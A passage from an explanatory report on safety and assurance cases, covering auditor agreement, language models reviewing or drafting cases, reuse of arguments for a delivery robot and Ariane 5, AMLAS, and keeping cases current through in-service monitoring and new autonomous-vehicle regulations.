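Adler and Klaes suggest that regulators could require every developer's argument to support the same main claims. In their own argument structure for a trained model, the main claims are that the developers have reduced the probability of critical failures as far as reasonably practicable, and that the remaining probability meets a target. Two auditors can easily agree on whether a measured failure rate is below a target, but they may still disagree about whether the test data represent real use and how much more money it would be reasonable to spend on safety.

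Huang and colleagues have software apply the criteria. They used an automatic solver to prove several properties of their rules, for instance that strengthening a control can never make an attack look more feasible. Anyone who enters the same scores gets the same result, so assessors can disagree only about the scores and the choice of rules.

The assessors often disagreed when a project's documents described a safeguard but no file showed that the project enforced it. A more exact rubric could settle such cases by stating which file earns which score. When the evidence remained ambiguous after a joint check, the assessors kept the lower score. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show which assessor was right.

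Outside assessors have less reason to please the developer. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, give them a framework consisting of interview questions, a table of who is responsible for what, a rubric of good practice and a template for the final report. The team tried the framework on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts. The team found early evidence that it is usable and reveals problems specific to each system.

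Common questions should at least stop assessors from examining entirely different things. Testing whether the framework also produces the same verdicts would require two teams to assess one system separately and compare their ratings before discussing them. Kim and colleagues also note that outside auditors may lack access to important data. An adviser can also be formally independent without challenging anything, as the Nimrod case shows.

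*Building Confidence* (Haugen, 2025) gives assessors a way to think about how objective the support for a claim is. It distinguishes the methods that produced the evidence, the reasoning about it (including the assessor's values and independence from the developer), and the social process by which experts come to agree. For the robot's brake tests, an assessor might ask whether the sensors were accurate, whether the person interpreting the results works for the manufacturer, and whether specialists in both braking and warehouse work accept the conclusion.

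Haugen deliberately provides no score. He argues that the three aspects overlap and that adding up points would misrepresent them, so experts have to judge the whole in context. He also holds that how much uncertainty people will accept in a claim depends on the risk and on what they already believe. His questions could make a disagreement easier to explain, but two experts can answer them all identically and still disagree on whether the robot should go into service.

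### Language models as reviewers

A safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) warns that reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may check mainly its presentation. A language model can read all the material and apply the same instructions to every page.

Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and put them into prompts. They then had four models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) review several assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. Most of the models reviewed fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. But some comments described things that weren't in the cases, and others were too general to help the developers. The team concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

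Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But Yu and colleagues rated how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, and a review could score perfectly on all three and still miss the most important hazard. Graydon and Holloway want anyone who proposes a method for calculating confidence to show that typical users get trustworthy results with it, and the same requirement applies here.

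One way to test this is to plant known flaws in otherwise sound cases. Suppose a model finds 15 of 20 planted flaws and also reports 45 problems that don't exist. Its users have to check 60 comments to find the 15 real flaws, which may still be quicker than reading 500 pages. Giving the same test separately to several human reviewers would show how many flaws they find and whether they find the same ones.

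The benefit also depends on how people use the model. If a human reviewer finds 60 per cent of flaws, the model finds 75 per cent, and they miss flaws independently, together they find 90 per cent. If the reviewer reads only the model's comments, the review catches at most 75 per cent. The reviewer should therefore finish an independent review before seeing what the model found.

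## Reusing an argument for another system or context

*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) notes that drafting and revising an assurance case by hand can take several months. Engineers therefore reuse parts of earlier cases, which saves work for both developers and reviewers and spreads good practice. But *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) warns that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous.

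How much work remains depends on what the engineers reuse.

| What they reuse | Example | What they have to show again |
|---|---|---|
| The argument's structure | "The robot stops in time" rests on detection, reaction and braking | Every subclaim, and that the new context needs no others |
| A general theory | How many failure-free tests support a given failure rate | That the theory suits this system and that they applied it correctly |
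| A module with a contract | A brake unit that comes with its own assurance case | That the new surroundings meet the unit's assumptions |
| The evidence itself | A log of 10,000 test approaches | That the system and conditions in the test match the new ones |

The structure of a safety argument is the easiest part to reuse for a new robot, but on its own it doesn't support any claim about that robot. The strongest support comes from the evidence, which is the hardest part to reuse.

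Bloomfield and Rushby use "theory" to mean an established method of analysis or testing, such as the formula for the number of failure-free tests. The formula is the same for any robot, but engineers must still show that their tests meet its conditions in the new context.

### How a pattern works

An argument pattern is a diagram with some parts left open. In GSN, curly brackets mark a parameter, as in "{robot} stops before it touches a person in {place}". A filled circle on a link means the engineer should repeat the branch, for instance once for each hazard. A filled diamond marks a choice between branches, such as using a wall-mounted sensor or a lower speed limit to control the danger at blind corners. A small triangle under a claim means the claim still has parameters to fill in, and a hollow diamond means it still needs support.

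Filling in the new system's names is the easy part of reusing an argument pattern. If the original system had six hazards and the new one has nine, an engineer who copies the six branches and changes the robot's name produces a diagram that looks finished but omits three hazards. Having to support the side claim that the hazard list is complete should prevent this, so a good pattern includes side claims along with the main structure.

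### From a dry campus to a snowy city

Suppose a university uses a delivery robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second. It detects pedestrians at 3.0 metres, engages its brakes 0.2 seconds later and then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. All figures in this example are invented. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the two together cover 2.03 metres before the robot stops, which leaves 0.97 metres between them.

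A city with snowy winters now wants the same robot. The city's engineers mark each claim in the university's assurance case as "kept" if the claim and its support still hold, "retested" if it may be true but needs new evidence, and "lost" if it is false in the city.

| Claim in the campus case | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The formula for the stopping distance is correct | Kept | The same physics applies |
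| The computer sends the brake command within 0.1 seconds | Kept | Same software and computer, in a heated case |
| The brakes engage within 0.1 seconds of the command | Retested | Cold may stiffen the mechanism |
| The detector registers pedestrians by 3.0 metres | Retested | Falling snow, hoods and umbrellas |
| The robot loses 2.5 metres per second of speed every second | Lost | On packed snow it loses only 1.0 |
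| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second | Lost | Joggers approach at 3 |
| The list of hazards is complete | Lost | Snowbanks hide children, and the route crosses roads |

The brakes pass their retest, but in snow the detector does not detect pedestrians until they are 2.5 metres away. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot and a person walking towards it would together cover 4.15 metres before the robot stops, so the argument fails. Slowing the robot to 0.9 metres per second reduces the total to 2.35 metres, which is within the detection range. With a jogger, the total at that speed is 3.89 metres, and the robot has to slow to 0.5 metres per second to bring it down to 2.33 metres. A one-kilometre delivery would then take 33 minutes instead of 11, so the city may prefer to pay for a better detector.

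Some of the campus evidence may still be useful if the engineers recorded it separately for different conditions, as Dong and colleagues do with their cells. Suppose the detector missed one pedestrian in 5,000 on dry days on campus, and new tests show that it misses one in 250 in snow. If 30 per cent of the city's encounters happen in snow, it would miss 0.7 × 0.0002 + 0.3 × 0.004 of pedestrians there, or about one in 750, which exceeds a limit of one in 1,000. At 20 per cent it would just meet the limit. This calculation reuses the dry-day figure, so somebody has to justify the assumption that the city's pedestrians on dry days look like those on campus, even though a campus has few toddlers.

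### Modules and their contracts

The brake claim failed in the city even though nothing was wrong with the brakes. Contracts make this kind of failure easier to find. McGeorge and Glomsrud adapt an approach from software design in which each component has a contract. The contract lists assumptions about the component's surroundings and states what the component guarantees if they hold. The brake unit's contract could assume dry pavement and guarantee that the robot slows by at least 2.5 metres per second every second.

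The specialists who build the unit write an assurance module showing that the guarantee follows from the assumptions, and they can do this without knowing anything about the rest of the robot. A separate refinement module then shows that the guarantee is strong enough for whatever depends on it. If the stopping argument assumes that the robot slows by at least 2.0 metres per second every second, the refinement module only has to show that the guaranteed 2.5 is more than 2.0.

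Keeping this link in its own module limits the work when a part changes. Suppose the manufacturer fits cheaper brakes that guarantee 2.2. The new brakes need their own module, and somebody has to check that 2.2 is still more than 2.0, but the stopping argument doesn't change. In an earlier version of the approach, a system's argument could rest directly on a component's guarantee, so engineers had to recheck the whole argument whenever that guarantee changed.

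The brake module's guarantee assumes dry pavement, so it doesn't apply in a snowy city, even though the module is still valid. An engineer can see this immediately from the module's contract, but not from the statement "the brakes are certified", which omits the condition.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its designers had reused software from Ariane 4 in the unit that measures the rocket's position and motion. According to the inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, the software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had just failed in the same way. The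 main computer then processed diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The engineers had analysed the conversion for Ariane 4 and deliberately left it unprotected, partly to save computing time, because they believed the number was physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the requirements for the reused unit didn't include Ariane 5's flight path. The calculation that failed also served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

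A contract for the unit would have guaranteed correct flight data on the assumption that this number stayed below 32,768. The refinement module would have required engineers to show that Ariane 5's flight path met the assumption, and a short calculation would have revealed that it didn't. This only works if the assumption is in the contract, though, and people tend to leave out conditions that have always held. This one was harder to notice because no Ariane 4 flight had come close to breaking it.

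### AMLAS: six stages for a learned component

Contracts are harder to write for a neural network because nobody can say exactly which images it will handle correctly. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, gives developers an argument pattern for each stage of building such a component. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a detector of stop signs for a self-driving car:

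1. **Scoping.** The engineers describe the car, its surroundings and the detector's job, and derive safety requirements from the hazards. The detector must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of video frames within 80 metres, report a false one in less than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into measures that suit machine learning. Here the detector needs a mean average precision (a combined score for finding, labelling and locating objects) of at least 0.90, across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.
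3. **Data.** They show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep one set away from the developers for later verification.
4. **Learning.** The developers record why they chose the type of model and the training method, then select a model that balances missed signs against false ones.
5. **Verification.** The engineers test the chosen model on the reserved data, which include the most difficult realistic cases. They might add artificial fog until the score drops below 0.90, then compare that level with the fog they expect on the road.
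6. **Deployment.** They check the assumptions about hardware, software and surroundings, and repeat tests on the car's own computer. In the example, this computer needs a lighter version of the software that stores the network's weights less precisely, so it could perform worse than the model they verified.

The second stage needs particular care because a mean average precision of 0.90 doesn't by itself guarantee that the detector finds the sign in 95 per cent of frames. The engineers must show that a model with this score meets all three original requirements. The third stage can be a lot of work because the listed ranges give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 1,728, combinations of conditions for each type of sign, and the example requires images of every combination that can occur in practice.

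The engineers in the example also reuse evidence from another context. The images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the engineers remove pictures of signs that don't exist on British roads. That may not be enough, because Germans drive on the right and most signs in the pictures stand on the opposite side of the road from those the car will meet. Unless the reserved data came from British roads, the engineers couldn't use them to find out whether this matters.

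Teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends sepsis treatment, one that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and a satellite that detects wildfires. Paterson and colleagues say such studies show that the method has some applicability, and they are still evaluating how effective it is.

### From the component to the people affected

AMLAS assumes that somebody has already identified the right safety requirements for the whole car. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) covers this gap by combining AMLAS with two other sets of patterns from York. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and the combined argument has three levels.

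PRAISE, a set of patterns for ethical arguments, supplies the top level of the argument. Its main claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system, including what it does outside its intended conditions. AMLAS covers each component trained for a specific purpose. The links between levels use the pattern symbols, so one ethical argument can rest on several system arguments, and each system argument can rest on arguments about several models. An aviation case might need separate system arguments for ground and airborne equipment.

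Moving the delivery robot to the city affects all three levels. The detector needs new tests under AMLAS, and under SACE the engineers have to say what the robot does in a blizzard. The ethical argument also changes, which an engineer who carried over only the technical argument would miss. On campus, many of the people who risk a collision also order deliveries, but in the city the robot may block the only cleared strip of pavement for a wheelchair user who never orders anything.

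In the sepsis system, a hazard led to a change in training. Sudden large changes in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, can harm a patient. Habli and colleagues report that the original model recommended such changes in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians treating the same patients made them in 3 per cent. The developers added a penalty for large changes and gave the model information about the relative change in dose, which reduced its rate to 8 per cent. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so the clinical part of the argument would have to include a reason why it is acceptable.

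### Templates for general-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where people will use it, so a method that starts from the intended context doesn't fit well. Habli and colleagues therefore add a separate pattern, adapted from work by Clymer and colleagues. Its top claim is that the model's capabilities don't cause unacceptable outcomes. For each dangerous capability, the developer can argue either that the model can't cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk.

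Goemans and colleagues have already written a template for the "inability" branch that covers cyberattacks, and Barrett and colleagues used it for their confidence calculations. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the template divides the claim of inability into subclaims and supports them with evaluations of the model. A developer can reuse this structure for a new model but not the old test results, because they describe a different model.

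The side claims also need fresh support, especially the claim that the evaluators tried hard enough. Suppose a model succeeds at dangerous tasks on 2 per cent of attempts. An evaluator who tries each of 20 tasks once has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries a single task 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If a new model can do the tasks reliably, this template no longer works and the developer has to base the argument on controls instead.

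Lee and colleagues wanted a more general set of templates. They reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence in them, then proposed four patterns:

- **Discovery-driven evaluation** is for systems whose abilities and risks emerge only during testing. The argument combines limits on use with an explanation of each newly found hazard and how the developers dealt with it.
- **Marginal risk without ground truth** is for tasks with no known correct answers. The developers argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces.
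- **Continuous evolution** covers updates to a deployed system.
- **The threshold comparator** is for decisions with several numerical limits, which may conflict. The developers justify the limits and how they combine them.

Lee and colleagues also describe reuse by analogy. In their example, a new diagnostic tool has the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and only the interface differs, so its developers infer that it is safe. They caution that such analogies need careful justification. The new interface could make the tool unsafe, for instance if doctors overlook a warning that the old one displayed in red. The case for reusing Ariane 4's software relied on the same kind of analogy.

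### The tender-evaluation example

Lee and colleagues tried the marginal-risk pattern on a pilot system for a government. Two officials normally score each bid for a public contract independently. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them. There are no correct scores to compare with, so they claimed that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8 per cent with the AI and 3.0 per cent with two people. They conclude that the government can safely adopt the system, with continued monitoring.

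The figures don't justify so much confidence. If they are shares of the 200 bids, the two processes differ by less than half a bid. If they are treated as separate samples, a rough 95 per cent range for the difference runs from 3.5 percentage points better to 3.1 points worse. The limit is also unclear, because the pattern applies it to the difference between the two processes, while the example compares the AI pair's own 2.8 per cent with a limit of 5.

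A low inconsistency rate is also weak evidence of fairness. If the model and the official both favor polished writing, they will agree and still treat small firms unfairly. Lee and colleagues also measured fairness but report figures only for inconsistency. A stronger test would compare the scores of paired bids that differ only in writing style or firm size.

### Letting a language model fill in the blanks

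Odu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, two older OpenAI models, could fill in patterns for four systems: a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, an underwater robot, a drug pump and instant-messaging software. They compared each result with a case people had already written. One of their measures scored how similar the two texts were in meaning, with 1 for identical text.

When the models received only the system's name and the type of case to write, their median scores never exceeded 0.23. When given a pattern, its rules, facts about the system and a worked example, GPT-4o scored 0.92 for both the aircraft system and the underwater robot, 0.73 for the pump and 0.71 for the messaging software.

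A model can score highly without understanding the system. For the aircraft system, GPT-4o scored 0.91 even when the prompt left out the facts about it. The model may have known the system from its training. Copying the pattern also earns a good score, because much of the text in a finished case comes straight from it. For the pump, whose pattern has 21 blanks compared with the aircraft system's 10, leaving out the facts halved the score, from 0.73 to 0.37.

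Branches that need repeating caused the most trouble. The human-written case for the underwater robot has 24 elements. In one comparison, GPT-4o produced 42 and GPT-4 Turbo only 18, partly because the pattern used "one or more" instead of an exact number. A hurried engineer can leave out hazards for the same reason. Two of the researchers rated the best set of results on a scale from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable), and the averages for each system ranged from 2 to 3.8. Odu and colleagues recommend that people and models do the work together.

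Newer models would probably do better at this task, and research on it continues. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), for example, covers cases for compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. But more fluent models also make it easier to produce a case that looks complete when nobody has thought it through.

### Do templates hide gaps or reveal them?

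The main objection to templates is that people who have a form to complete may concentrate on completing it rather than on whether the system is safe. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can turn into a bureaucratic exercise, as the Nimrod inquiry found, and a template makes such an exercise easier.

Supporters reply that a blank draws attention to something the engineers might have forgotten. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, point out that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, includes prompts such as "Have you considered this?" They work for Edge Case Research, a company that helps developers of autonomous vehicles with safety, so they have an interest in such frameworks. But engineers do need reminders. Lee and colleagues found that studies often claim a system is no worse than a baseline without saying how well anyone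 had checked that baseline, and their templates require developers to name the baseline.

The tender example supports both sides. Because the pattern requires a comparison and a limit, a reader can quickly see that the limit applies to the wrong quantity. But the pattern's own example has every field filled in, and its conclusion is still too strong. The evidence from a medical case is also mixed. Paterson and colleagues report that a team used AMLAS for a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, and that new hazards emerged during deployment. In one, the system correctly detects cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue. AMLAS had not led the team to this hazard during design, although its deployment stage gave them a reason to revisit the hazard analysis.

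No controlled comparison seems to have settled whether patterns improve safety claims. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, surveyed two decades of work on patterns and found a lack of research on how they do so. Habli and colleagues (2025) wrote that organisations adopt safety cases in general because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Engineers interviewed by Diemert and colleagues found about 25 new problems by searching for defeaters, which supports systematic questioning but not patterns in particular.

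Researchers could test templates by giving several teams the same system, whose hazards the researchers already know, and letting half the teams use a template. The researchers would count the hazards each team missed and the claims it marked as supported without good evidence. Teams with a template could well miss fewer hazards but mark more claims as supported without good evidence.

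## Keeping the argument true as the system changes

A template can help engineers write the first version of an assurance case. But once a robot is in service, its software, parts and surroundings soon change, and someone has to work out which of the case's claims still hold.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a set of slides for a meeting on software certification, summarises the traditional view that engineers shouldn't update an assurance argument often, because having to change it after the system has entered service would mean it was invalid to begin with. This view is reasonable for a machine whose design stays fixed for years, but it doesn't suit a detector that its developers retrain every month.

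In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed instead that engineers revise a safety case throughout a system's life, and illustrated this with an example from aviation. Their main idea was to connect monitoring to the argument, so that what engineers observe in service leads to specific changes in the case. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, which would link claims about a model to measurements so that software can flag the claims a new result puts in doubt. The researchers tried this on a template for arguments about cyberattacks.

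### The update cycle

Keeping a case current takes six steps:

1. **Record** which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on.
2. **Monitor** the assumptions while the system is in use.
3. **Detect** a change, which may be planned, like a new part, or unplanned, like a run of odd readings.
4. **Analyse its impact** by following the recorded links to every claim the change could affect.
5. **Regenerate** the evidence that no longer applies.
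6. **Review and reissue** the case, with a new version number.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, by Dhaminda Abeywickrama and colleagues, describes such a cycle for a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear store. The robot visits four points in a fixed order and measures the radiation at each. If a reading exceeds a first threshold, the robot switches from Patrol mode to Caution mode and slows down. If a reading exceeds a second threshold, the robot enters Emergency Retrieval mode, stops and waits for someone to fetch it.

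The team used two programs to produce evidence before deployment. FDR4 proves logical claims about the controller, for example that each radiation level leads to the right speed. PRISM, the model checker from the table-leg study, calculates the risks of a patrol. In its model, each move has an assumed 1 per cent chance of entering a forbidden zone, and each radiation reading has an 8 per cent chance of reaching the warning level and a 2 per cent chance of reaching the critical level.

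The robot completes a patrol if it makes four moves without straying and gets no critical reading after any of the first three. If the controller always reacts before the next move, its chance of completing a patrol is 0.99⁴ × 0.98³, or about 90 per cent.

In the assurance case diagram, engineers tag claims that may need attention later. One tag links a claim to its monitor, and another gives an estimate of the work needed to produce the evidence again. An assumption monitor checks a condition on the sensor data or the control software. A confidence monitor tracks a score for the claim and compares it with a minimum, such as 0.95. If either check fails, the claim reopens with a log of what happened attached.

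The radiation figures are an obvious thing to monitor. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a nuclear inspection mission that assumes radiation in the room stays stable once the robot is there. If the 2 per cent chance of a critical reading is right, about four of 200 readings should be critical, and the chance of seeing 12 or more is less than 0.1 per cent. If that happens, the claim about completing patrols should be reopened, because 12 in 200 is 6 per cent, and at that rate the robot would complete only about 80 per cent of patrols.

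### Changing the radiation sensor

Suppose the operator replaces the radiation sensor. The details of this change are invented. The new sensor sends the controller the same three levels (safe, warning and critical), but it takes 5 seconds instead of 1 to register a rise, and it uses more power. The robot patrols at 0.5 metres per second.

The engineers collect model changes, monitor logs, any incident reports and reopened claims. They then mark each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain.

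| Claim | Mark | Reason | Cost of new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each radiation level leads to the right speed | Valid | The controller and the three levels are the same | None |
| The controller ignores operator commands outside Patrol mode | Valid | The sensor plays no part in this | None |
| The robot slows within 1 metre of entering a warning area | Invalid | It travels 2.5 metres in 5 seconds | 2 days |
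| The battery lasts for the whole patrol | Uncertain | Nobody has measured the power use with the new sensor | Half a day |
| The sensor reports the correct level | Uncertain | The calibration records belong to the old sensor | 3 days |

Under the team's scheme, engineers decide what to do first by weighing the effort each piece of evidence takes against how critical the claim is to safety. The battery test takes the least effort, and a failure could rule out the new sensor before anyone spends three days calibrating it. But the engineers first have to decide how to repair the invalid claim. If they slow the robot to 0.2 metres per second, it travels only 1 metre while the sensor responds, but each move takes two and a half times as long. The sensor uses power throughout, so a battery test at the old speed would be misleading.

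In the published model, the battery starts at 100 points and each move in Patrol mode uses 20. The robot abandons the patrol if it has fewer than 30 points left before a move. With the old sensor, it has 40 points before the last move. If tests show that each move now uses 24 points, it has only 28 at that stage and abandons the patrol. In the model, it could then finish only if a warning had put it in Caution mode early enough to save power. At 23 points per move, it would have 31 left and complete the patrol. PRISM can recalculate these results quickly, but someone has to measure how much power each move uses.

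The marks are only as accurate as the recorded links. Suppose the new sensor sits on a taller mast that blocks part of the lidar's view. If nobody recorded a link between the radiation sensor and obstacle avoidance, the claim about avoiding obstacles will still count as valid. Engineers can guard against this by linking everything on the robot to everything else, but then they have to review the whole case again after each small change.

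*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* reports that a review of safety-case maintenance by Cârlan and colleagues found that impact analyses tend to be overly pessimistic and that the work is mostly manual, costly and error-prone. Module contracts can narrow the search for affected parts of the safety case, as they did for the delivery robot with cheaper brakes. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat (2015), in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, applied a maintenance process to a real industrial system and added steps for identifying what a change could affect.

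### How much of the cycle exists

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of their framework that works before deployment. They leave the running monitors, live confidence scores and automatic impact analysis to future work, so their robot example illustrates how the cycle should work but doesn't test it.

The team built one part of this, a plug-in for PRISM. When an engineer saves the file that lists the properties to check, the plug-in runs PRISM and writes the results into a new argument with one subclaim per property. Engineers still have to link the FDR4 results and add the tags by hand. The battery figures are in the model file, so, judging by the team's description, an engineer who changed the drain from 20 to 24 would also have to save the property file before the plug-in ran again.

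A person also has to check what the regenerated argument means. One of the published properties is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. Its formula instead requires that, with probability 1, every patrol reaches a point where radiation is at warning level and the robot is in Caution mode. In the model, about 63 per cent of patrols finish without any raised reading ((0.99 × 0.90)⁴ ≈ 0.63), so the formula is false even for a robot that always reacts correctly. The plug-in can recheck the formula after every change without detecting that it doesn't match the sentence beside it.

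### Indicators that test a claim in service

A safety performance indicator (SPI) compares a measurement from the system with a threshold to test a particular claim. UL 4600 requires SPIs in the safety case. For the warehouse robot, one SPI could count how often the laser scanner stops the robot for a person the detector missed. If that happens for more than one person in 1,000, the claim about the detector's miss rate is in doubt.

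Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that staying below the threshold doesn't prove the claim, although crossing it counts against the claim. The scanner count, for instance, leaves out anyone both devices missed.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as the scanner count, should give a warning before anyone gets hurt. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone.

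Ratiu and colleagues also look for ways the whole approach could fail. A large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all, and the team may analyse a violation too late to prevent an accident. They propose extra monitors, called meta-SPIs, to detect such failures. One flags any accident that no lower-level indicator predicted. Another flags new violations of an indicator that arrive before the team has finished analysing the earlier ones. If violations arrive every three days and each analysis takes five, the team will have analysed only six of the first ten after 30 days. In that case, they propose immediate precautions, which could mean slowing the vehicles, reducing the operating area or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. They have not yet validated the meta-SPIs in practice.

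In-service measurements can also reveal changes that people make gradually for good reasons. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) discusses practical drift, in which operators relax safety margins to improve performance and nobody notices the added risk because no accident follows.

Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to follow the runway's centreline. One safeguard disengages the network when it can't be trusted, such as when the markings are obscured. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests before deployment, or 75 per cent. The operators then let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acted, to free the runway sooner. Judged by the original requirement, the safeguard failed in four of the next ten taxi operations. Adding the counts gives 30 successes out of 42, or 71 per cent.

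Denney and Pai put this figure into a model of how aircraft run off the side of the runway, along with a higher estimate of how often the markings are obscured. The probability of such an event rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, or 1.49 times the approved level. The official risk category stays the same, so anyone looking only at categories would miss the increase. When the operators also delay the emergency braking, the probability reaches about 15 times the approved level, even though no aircraft has left the runway.

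The calculation probably understates the first increase because it counts the six operations without a failure as successes for the safeguard, while assuming that the aircraft needed the safeguard for obscured markings only four times. If that assumption is right, the safeguard failed all four times, and its combined record is 24 out of 36, or 67 per cent.

### Updating confidence while the system runs

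According to *CUBICS* (2026), run-time monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint and do not quantify confidence in its failure rate. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) turns such reports into a running measure of confidence.

Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r observations for the claim and s against it, in the version they use, these are

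belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The paper's example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty because the test data may be poor. While the car drives in a simulator, a monitor checks ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

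Each group of ten frames changes the opinion in two stages. The first adds the new observations to the old ones. The second applies a penalty for violations, which moves some belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

Suppose the first 18 frames are all good and the next ten include two violations. Taken alone, those ten frames have a disbelief of 2/12, or one sixth. Suppose also that the penalty moves the same share of the belief to disbelief.

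| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0 | 0.100 |
| After adding the ten frames | 0.867 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| After the penalty | 0.722 | 0.211 | 0.067 |

Ordinary counting would lower the figure only to 0.867. Herd and Heinemann want a sharper drop because a violation may call for prompt action, while a few good frames are only weak evidence of safety.

The recovery is harder to justify because the method assumes that the groups are independent. In this example, belief is back above 0.90 after six groups without a violation. At ten frames a second, that takes six seconds, and the same few cones may be in view the whole time. Herd and Heinemann plan to relax the independence assumption.

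With a longer record, the same rule has the opposite problem. If the detector starts with 10,000 good frames, the same two violations cut belief from nearly 1 to 0.833, and it takes 671 clean groups, or about 11 minutes, to get back to 0.90. The penalty turns a sixth of the accumulated good evidence into evidence against the claim, so a detector with a better history recovers more slowly. A different penalty could avoid this, but the example shows why engineers should test an update rule on both short and long records.

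The simulator also provides the exact position of every cone, so the monitor can count the ones the detector missed. A car on a real road doesn't have this information and would need a substitute, such as a second sensor or a person who checks recordings later, and the substitute would also make mistakes.

### What the rules require after deployment

UL 4600 connects indicators directly to the argument. As Ratiu and colleagues explain, developers must collect violations, link the data to the version of the component it came from, and use it to improve the product. Before a software update, they must address the risks it brings and consider whether the indicators need to change. For the inspection robot, an indicator that assumed a one-second sensor response would have to change along with the sensor.

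Regulations for automated driving increasingly cover what happens after approval. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules that require manufacturers to have audited safety management for a system's whole life and to monitor and report its performance continuously (UN News, 2026). The rules consist of a regulation for approving vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, and a global technical regulation. The main demands of the global technical regulation include a comprehensive safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Japan's representative explained in March that both drafts rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks.

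Inside Global Tech reports that California now requires an extensive safety case from manufacturers who want a permit to test or deploy autonomous vehicles. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) advises manufacturers to check whether their incident reporting and change management processes meet the new rules.

A manufacturer can report performance without updating its safety argument. For example, it could send a regulator accurate monthly figures on hard braking while its safety case still contains the estimate from before launch, so somebody has to compare the two. The UN working group has put safety performance indicators on the agenda for its next round of work, which could make that comparison more systematic.

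Kapusta and colleagues propose that developers of US military systems write a plan before deployment for maintaining assurance. The plan would cover monitoring, incidents and changes such as retraining. It would also schedule regular reassessments, with extra ones after major changes or when an unanticipated risk appears.

### From one AI model to the next

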